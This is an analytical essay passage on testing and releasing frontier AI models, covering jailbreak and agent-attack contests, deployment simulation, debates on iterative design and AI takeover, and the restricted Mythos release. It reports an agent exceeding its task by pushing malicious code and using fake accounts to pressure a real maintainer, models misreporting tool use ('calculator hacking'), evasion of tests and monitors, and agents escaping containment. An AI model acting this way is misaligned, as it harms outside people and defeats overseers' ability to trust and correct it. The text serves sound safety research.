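*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one of the largest public contests to find flaws in AI agents. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The contest offered $171,800 in prizes and covered 22 models, some not yet released, in 44 simulated jobs. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking. The agents' tools were simulated, so a successful attack on an agent that handled medical records exposed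 no real patient's data.

About one in 29 attacks in the contest succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most of the agents broke nearly every rule tested within 10 to 100 attempts. A developer can find faults this common without millions of customers if it has skilled testers with a reason to try.

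A larger group of people can still find problems that a smaller group misses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of filters meant to block questions about weapons. In the first, 183 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but none of them found one.

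Anthropic then let anyone try an updated version for a week, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. The filters held for five days. By the end of the week, four people had got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

The two tests differed in more than who could join, so the result isn't clear evidence for public testing. The prototype had been stricter, and refused so many harmless questions that Anthropic considered it impractical. The public test also had an automatic grader that told people at once whether an answer counted, so they could adjust their approach much faster than a real criminal could. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it would have tried to block successful methods as it found them. The hours of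 effort were similar, so the extra people may have helped mainly by bringing different ideas.

The week did show that the invited testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak in the prototype was not good evidence that nobody could find one in the version Anthropic hoped to use. Anthropic learned this before putting the filters on its main service. A contest of this kind works well for jailbreaks because success is clearly defined. It would not have shown Microsoft that people wanted to befriend a search engine, since contestants attack the model instead of using it as customers do.

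### How well tests predict use

Individual cases can't show how often tests go wrong, because people write about the failures and seldom about the launches that went as expected. Measuring how often they do requires making predictions before a release and checking them afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

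The researchers replayed real conversations that users had held with an existing model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. After OpenAI released the new model, the researchers graded its real replies in the same way and compared the two rates of misbehaviour. They did this for several models, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at the results.

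They compared this with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the standard test correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions from the replayed conversations were right 92 per cent of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour, and 84 per cent of the time for all 20 kinds.

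The 54 per cent figure strongly supports the claim that ordinary testing misses much of what happens in use, particularly because OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company uses this test in its launch decisions. Difficult prompts, however, mainly show how a model behaves under pressure. A model can get better at resisting unusual attacks while getting worse in ordinary conversation, and a developer needs to know about both.

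Replaying conversations improves on the standard test without releasing the new model to customers. Real conversations also contain fewer clues that let models recognise a test. According to OpenAI, the typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the prediction might have been 15 or about 7.

Some errors were much larger. The worst involved "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had carried out a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 35,000 cases a day instead of the predicted 1,700.

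For GPT-5.4, replay also did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates barely changed. Replay was more useful for the larger changes, which developers most need to know about before a launch. Its estimate was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

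Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the period. Williams and colleagues later found that an automatic search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is an encouraging sign that the method can find kinds of fault nobody has thought of, but the evidence is limited to one fairly common fault, and they were looking for it after the fact.

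Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service, with changes in what users asked playing a smaller part. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced their worst error for GPT-5.4 to a factor of about 2.5. This matters to the dispute because engineers can improve a simulation without releasing anything.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on other systems. Testing an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. So for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the computer by supplying the results of each command. At first, a judge comparing simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the second model had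 a copy of the code and records of earlier commands, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to what guessing would produce.

Outsiders can do a weaker version of this. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Their predictions were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates, so an independent researcher could learn something about how a chatbot will behave without seeing the company's records. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the rest. Old chats contain few examples of the long tasks that people now give to agents.

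OpenAI's own records have a milder form of the same weakness, because people mostly ask a model for things they think it can do. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, conversations with the older model will contain few requests for it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. After such a jump, a developer has to let some people use the new model to find out what they will do with it, though it can start with a few thousand users.

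The method also needs real conversations, which OpenAI has because it has released so many models to the public. Its past releases therefore did help with safety, roughly as the company says. But now that it has these records, it has less need to release the next chatbot to everyone to find that chatbot's common faults.

Like any other test, replay needs a very large sample to catch very rare faults. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations most likely to go wrong, then adjusting the estimate to account for that selection. They also recommend red teaming and other tests aimed directly at rare disasters, because even a sample weighted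 towards risky conversations may contain nothing that would trigger one.

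## Failures that trial and error may not correct

A fault that appears once in ten million conversations is hard to find, but a developer that checks enough conversations will eventually find it. Some researchers worry more about faults that stay hidden no matter how long anyone looks, or that first appear when it is too late to correct them. If the worst faults are like this, fixing smaller ones is poor evidence that developers can handle the worst.

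In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a version of this argument that people still dispute. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong, and keep fixing it until it works. Wentworth reasoned that if this cycle can make AI safe, humanity will probably survive, because developers will see the problems and fix them. He thinks AI is most likely to kill everyone in worlds where the cycle breaks, so people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on those worlds.

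### How the cycle can break

Wentworth briefly discusses two familiar ways trial and error could fail. If AI ability jumps suddenly, the first system after the jump might have to be safe on the first attempt. Or a model with its own aims might behave well to deceive its developers, who would see nothing to fix. Most of his essay is about failures that require neither a sudden jump nor a deceptive model.

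People can reward whatever hides a problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers then write software that fails without reporting an error. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and more and more faults go unnoticed.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, has the same defect. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they like more common. This corrects mistakes the raters notice but favours mistakes they regularly overlook. He considers it quite likely that a company will see a dangerous problem coming, train the model until the signs disappear, and believe it has fixed the problem.

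OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o partly fits this description, since users' ratings helped produce the flattery and then hid it during the company's trial. But the flattery was obvious to anyone who read the conversations.

Developers can also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works, and puts the plans online. They never think to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and using it to power a house wouldn't prompt them to. Other harms take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people emerged only after decades of large-scale use.

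An AI could suggest what to look for, but people would need to be able to check its advice. Wentworth compares people in this position to a medieval lord whose advisers disagree about a strange powder. One says it will explode, and another says it has a different use. The lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right, and testing the powder himself would be dangerous.

Finally, people may be unable to measure what they want. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on the difference between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping him decide whether he should. A system can learn persuasion by trial and error because votes are easy to count. Help with the decision is harder to measure, and a system trained on votes may become good at manipulating Bob.

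Not all of these examples favour caution before release. A company could have tested leaded petrol privately for two years and still missed the harm. Wentworth was also advising researchers on what to work on, which leaves open how companies should release models in the meantime.

### The step to systems that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on "the first really dangerous try" is fatal. He and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish between an earlier period, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and a later one, when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that developers can test their methods only in the earlier period but need them to work in the later one.

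The book's online supplement, quoted by a reader in the discussion of Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), offers a comparison. Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first let him be dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so you learn little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time, as with space probes, but only when they understand the machine very well. They think AI developers are nowhere near that level of understanding.

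Their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, so it would still apply even if OpenAI were right that progress is continuous. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that people can learn from their failures on one side of the gap, while on the other "failure kills the observer". Crossing the gap slowly doesn't remove the need for methods that work on both sides.

A change of conditions doesn't always make a method fail, though. As one commenter pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this particular change to matter because the later system has a real option to take over, while the earlier one does not. That is a strong reason if the model already has lasting aims that conflict with people's. Otherwise, the new option gives it no motive to behave differently.

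### What developers can learn beforehand

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected that the book assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is not. He expects many generations of AI systems that do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's, and perhaps run a real town before anyone lets them run a country. For the book's scenario to happen, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it much more likely that people would see increasingly large failures along the way. He can imagine people explaining these failures away and ending in disaster, but then humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

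A defender of the book answered that everyone in the dispute thinks earlier failures teach something. Developers may learn a great deal from jailbreaks and from models that resist retraining, but they would still have to show that the lessons apply to a model that could take over. Another commenter added that developers might improve a monitor after every failure it missed, but nobody could test the final version against a model with a real chance of taking over. Both sides can therefore agree that developers learn from early failures and that the last step is untested, but they disagree about how much danger remains.

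Critics of Wentworth have made a similar point, calling his split between two kinds of world a false dichotomy. Trial and error can help a little, a lot or almost enough, they argue, and in the last case better methods of finding and fixing faults could make it sufficient. He replied that companies will fix obvious faults anyway because customers complain about them, so extra research into such methods would matter only in a narrow range of cases. But he also put the chance that trial and error fails to align very powerful AI close to 100 per cent. Someone who puts it at 60 per cent has much more reason to improve the process.

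Even if trial and error would eventually work, it may also be too slow. A developer might need twenty rounds of correction but have time for only five before its models become dangerous.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms looks for a middle position. He imagines a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction, controlled by an extremely careful team with skilled people watching both its behaviour and its internals. He thinks building a superintelligence this way would be reckless, but doubts that anyone can know it would fail. He roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance of disaster from a jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception, and 70 per cent from confusion about what the team wants. If the three are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent.

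That is a very low chance for a project that could kill everyone, and Harms offers the figures only as thinking aloud. The result is also sensitive to small changes in his assumptions. If each danger were half as likely, the chance of success would be about 43 per cent. If the three dangers tended to occur together, it could be as high as 30 per cent with his individual estimates unchanged.

Wentworth replied that training for good behaviour acts on a model's outputs and doesn't directly select for how it produces them. A model could learn to write convincing reports of searching itself for bad intentions without actually searching. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see inside a pupil's head but can set harder questions, watch for cheating and leave the room, and each test gives some evidence that the pupil understands. Wentworth wasn't persuaded, because in his experience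 people who measure something easy in place of something difficult usually misunderstand how the two are related.

### Whether models recognise tests

A model can hold back bad behaviour until real use only if it can tell real use from a test. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of its Opus 4.5, both from 2025, could tell the difference to some extent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models and the earlier Opus 4.1 for sabotage of safety research and found none. But it warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

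In a later round of tests, UK AISI placed newer models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue it. The institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued 7 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. It again found no model starting sabotage unprompted, but it was concerned that the models were becoming more aware of being tested.

Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity showed signs that it considered it might be in a test. In its report on the later Mythos 5, Anthropic also described significant awareness of being tested, which the model did not always put into words.

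These findings give some support to the reply that research can make hidden problems visible. Mythos Preview suspected a test more often than its writing showed, and Anthropic found the other cases by examining the model's internals. But a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. An incident in July 2026 provides better evidence about behaviour.

### The UK institute's incident

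UK AISI gave several models cybersecurity challenges in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

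Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was not yet sure when the model realized it was acting in the real world.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for the institute by replaying the task in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real, then let the model continue.

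The extra evidence did not change Mythos 5's behaviour. It continued the attack in every replay that included all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly after about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

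Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One it often gave was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they could not confirm this because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

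This resembles Wentworth's silent software failure. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a false excuse, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company. But Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to complete its assignment, and nothing in the study suggests that it was waiting for a chance to take over. It also misbehaved openly, as Barak would expect of an early failure.

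The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Share of runs | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | It rarely suspected an alignment test: its reasoning raised the idea in 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
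| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It ran out of space for text in 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
| Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | 1%, 0.3% and 0% | Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles |

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt, so the test may exaggerate how badly it would behave in real use. But a model that suspects its alignment is being tested may hold back and look safer than it is. The researchers saw that this suspicion generally led models not to attack, so they can't tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's newer models comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's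 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

### Recognition also weakens tests before release

These findings are also a problem for staged release, because each of its steps depends on tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the tasks it treats as real and never in those it identifies as tests. If it identifies nine tests in ten, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 per cent and may widen access as a result. A trial with real users would give a rate much closer to 2 per cent.

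Mythos 5 gives some idea of how far standard tests can mislead. Before releasing the model, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in the institute's scenarios it attacked in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for Opus 4.8. The true gap may be smaller, since Opus 4.8 so often ran out of space. The institute measured the gap with a test designed after the July incident had given it a better idea of what to look for, which is the ordinary cycle of trial and error, carried out without a public release.

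More realistic tests would be harder to recognise, but realism can make a test dangerous. The institute's models could reach real people because it had connected them to the internet, which it no longer does by default. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this with other recent cases. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected theirs to the internet. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

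Real use doesn't completely remove the difficulty either. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models can also say this in real use. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic.

Early release is therefore better at exposing a model that misbehaves carelessly whenever it thinks the work is real, but it has no advantage with a model that waits until it could misbehave successfully. Such a model would behave well for a few hundred partners and for a hundred million users, so neither staged testing nor wide release would expose it, and wide release would give it more access. Developers would need other evidence, such as a reliable reading of the model's aims from its internals.

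### What observations would favour each side

*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* quotes the company Mechanize's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove false. The complaint has some force, because a model waiting for a chance to cause harm produces the same good record as a safe one. A Lawfare review of their book likewise said its thesis rested on questions they had not settled, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

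But a clean record can still be evidence that a model is safe, depending on how likely developers would be to catch a dangerous one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims. If developers would catch such a model nine times in ten, a clean record lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If they would catch it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 9 per cent. Barak's view is close to the first case, and Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's are close to the second.

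Researchers can partly measure the chance of detecting a hidden aim by training models to hide one and asking another team that doesn't know the aim to find it. Frequent success, including with more capable models, would favour Barak, while frequent failure would favour Wentworth, especially if the models became harder to catch as they improved. Success would not settle the dispute, because a planted aim may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

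Developers can also check whether their fixes last. They could train a fault away using one monitor, then look for it with a second monitor that had no part in the training. If both show the fault disappearing, and it doesn't return in the next, more capable model, trial and error is working. If only the first shows an improvement, the company has done what Wentworth's executive did. Wentworth's view would also gain support if models kept improving in tests while incidents in real use became no rarer.

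One participant in the discussion of Barak's post wanted to see failure rates close to zero on tasks that current models are able to do, with no deleted codebases, no lies in the models' written reasoning and no users driven into psychosis. The same person suggested, as an alternative, humans fully understanding the smallest version of GPT-2. Another participant warned that researchers who aim for zero failures may count every drop in the failure rate as progress, even if they are only making the problem harder to see.

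## How much time holding a model back buys

Holding a model back gives researchers time to look for hidden faults and gives others time to repair the systems it could attack. That time runs out when someone else releases the same abilities, and it does little good if nobody uses it. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a good test of both limits, because outsiders can date rivals' progress and count some of the repairs.

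### Who had Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to offer the model to the public, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

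Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A criminal could use the same skill to break into computers, and Anthropic had no safeguards good enough to prevent that. Anthropic expected other developers to have models with similar abilities before long, so it wanted the makers of the most important software to find and fix their flaws first.

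Independent tests supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The programmer Simon Willison backed Anthropic's decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

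According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group got into the restricted model on launch day through a contractor's systems. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026), relaying a report by Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access and had been using the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. A more dangerous group might have got in the same way, so defenders could not count on having the model to themselves even at the start.

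### The head start in months

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, but the first such model came out about three weeks later.

| Model | When it appeared | Time since 7 April | Who could use its cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | By 30 April | About 3 weeks | Vetted defenders; the public version had strict guardrails |
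| Fable 5, Anthropic's first public model of the Mythos class | 9 June | 2 months | The public, within new guardrails |
| Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | Late July, the planned date for its weights | Under 4 months | Anyone with the hardware, though it was weaker than Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, its successor | November, when Moonshot published the weights | About 7 months | Anyone with the hardware |

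Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the institute's simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, that difference means very little. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of shorter hacking tasks. But OpenAI restricted those abilities too, so its release did not give everyone access to an unguarded equivalent of Mythos.

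The public got a comparable model from Anthropic itself. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company now believed its new guardrails made the model safe enough for public use, while a version called Mythos 5 went to vetted users. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, but outsiders had almost no time to check them before the launch.

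Open models took longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. It completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 of the 32 steps (CAISI, 2026), compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. So by the summer an open model could sometimes complete a simulated attack that no model had completed before April, but less reliably than Mythos Preview.

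Kimi K3.1 Pro closed most of the remaining gap. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes it as the first open model to reach that level on the institute's new, better-protected simulated networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that it completed the attack on one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Mythos 5. It refused none of the institute's cyber tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Mythos 5 came out in June, about five months before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as the April preview, Kimi reached the preview's level about seven months after the preview came out.

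The length of the head start depends on which attackers the defenders fear. Defenders had two months before the public could use a model of that class, and then relied on Anthropic's guardrails to stop attackers from getting the same help. It was about seven months before anyone could download an equivalent and run it without restrictions.

### What defenders did with the time

Finding flaws was much easier than repairing them. In a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

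Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was a harder case. Anthropic itself scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and paid outside security firms to check the results. By 2 November, its public dashboard showed a count of 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, most of them without outside review, and knew of 629 that the maintainers had patched.

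That is about 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported. In May the figure for serious flaws alone was 75 out of 530, or 14 per cent. The two figures cover different kinds of flaw, and many of the later reports were recent, but there is no sign that maintainers were catching up. In May some had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch.

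The security company VulnCheck thinks the project has achieved little. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them added since September. He also reports that the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which makes him doubt that Mythos was ever as dangerous as Anthropic suggested.

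Some of this criticism goes too far. The 217 fixes come from a public list that shows less than the dashboard, where Anthropic counts 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, concludes that part of VulnCheck's case misreads the figures, and points out that nobody outside can see what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products. The small number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, or that defenders reached them first, which was the purpose of the project. The complaint about overloaded maintainers is much stronger, because Anthropic's own figures support it.

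Meanwhile, most defenders did not have the model. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it first gave access to about 50 partners and added about 150 more on 2 June. The first group included few organisations from power, water and healthcare, so many in those industries waited at least eight weeks for access.

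Anthropic replied that it could not open Mythos to everyone before it could block misuse, and that defenders could meanwhile find many flaws with models already on sale. In three weeks, its business customers had used one of those models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they worked faster than the open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. This is also an argument for wider access. If repair is the bottleneck, giving Mythos to another thousand people who scan volunteers' projects would mostly have added to the backlog of unfixed flaws, but a company that maintains its own code could have used the model to find flaws and fix them itself.

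The US government also affected who got the model. According to Axios, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic in April not to broaden access, over national security concerns. Martin reports that in June the government used export controls to order the company to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Anthropic's new partners that month came from more than 15 countries, so such an order could take the model away from defenders the company had chosen to help. In October Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

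### How far behind open models are

The seven months between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro are close to the usual gap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matched each leading open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June, did about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In December it judged that the gap was broadly unchanged.

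Other estimates are similar or shorter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure, based on a later GLM model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. These figures depend on which tests are used, since an open model can catch up on short puzzles while still losing track during long tasks. They also measure the gap between releases, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps a finished model private for three months.

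UK AISI calls this gap "preparation time", because defenders who can use the best closed models know roughly when everyone else will have the same abilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Even if the gap stays the same length, defenders may have more to do in it. Between February and April 2026, the best closed models went from never completing the institute's simulated attack to completing it in up to three out of ten attempts, so defenders had about as many months as before to prepare for a much more capable attacker. Attacks are also getting cheaper. A long test run cost the institute about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

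None of this shows that Anthropic's restriction slowed Moonshot. If Moonshot reached that level entirely through its own research, it would have published an equally good model in November even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public in April. In that case, holding the model back delayed misuse of Mythos itself but did not lengthen the gap.

The restriction would have mattered more if Chinese developers rely on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), because they can distill only models they can access. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict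 the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

People disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), one US official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results don't settle the matter, because although Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted users, Fable 5, a model in the same class, had been on public sale since June.

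If the US official is right, every wide release of a hosted model shortens its developer's lead, and limiting a model to a few partners for six months could delay equivalent open models by about as long. If distillation is a minor factor, the same restriction would delay a determined rival by a few weeks at most.

### What rivals do to each other's standards

A company that expects its rivals to catch up within weeks may decide that holding a model back is pointless. OpenAI allowed for this in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted by Goldman and Kahn). OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

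The clause is reasonable on grounds of marginal risk, because withholding a tool protects fewer people if criminals can already get it elsewhere. But it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the framework by saying "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus made a similar prediction and said competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions.

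OpenAI could now argue that Moonshot has met the clause's condition, since anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and it refused nothing in UK AISI's cyber tests. But in the months before those weights came out, OpenAI limited the cyber abilities that general users could reach in GPT-6 Astra and cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are some evidence against Marcus, although OpenAI made both before an unguarded open model this strong was available.

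Amodei believes competition can also improve standards, and calls this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that a careful company can publish its safety methods, which others can copy, and attract talented staff with its good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press can have the same effect.

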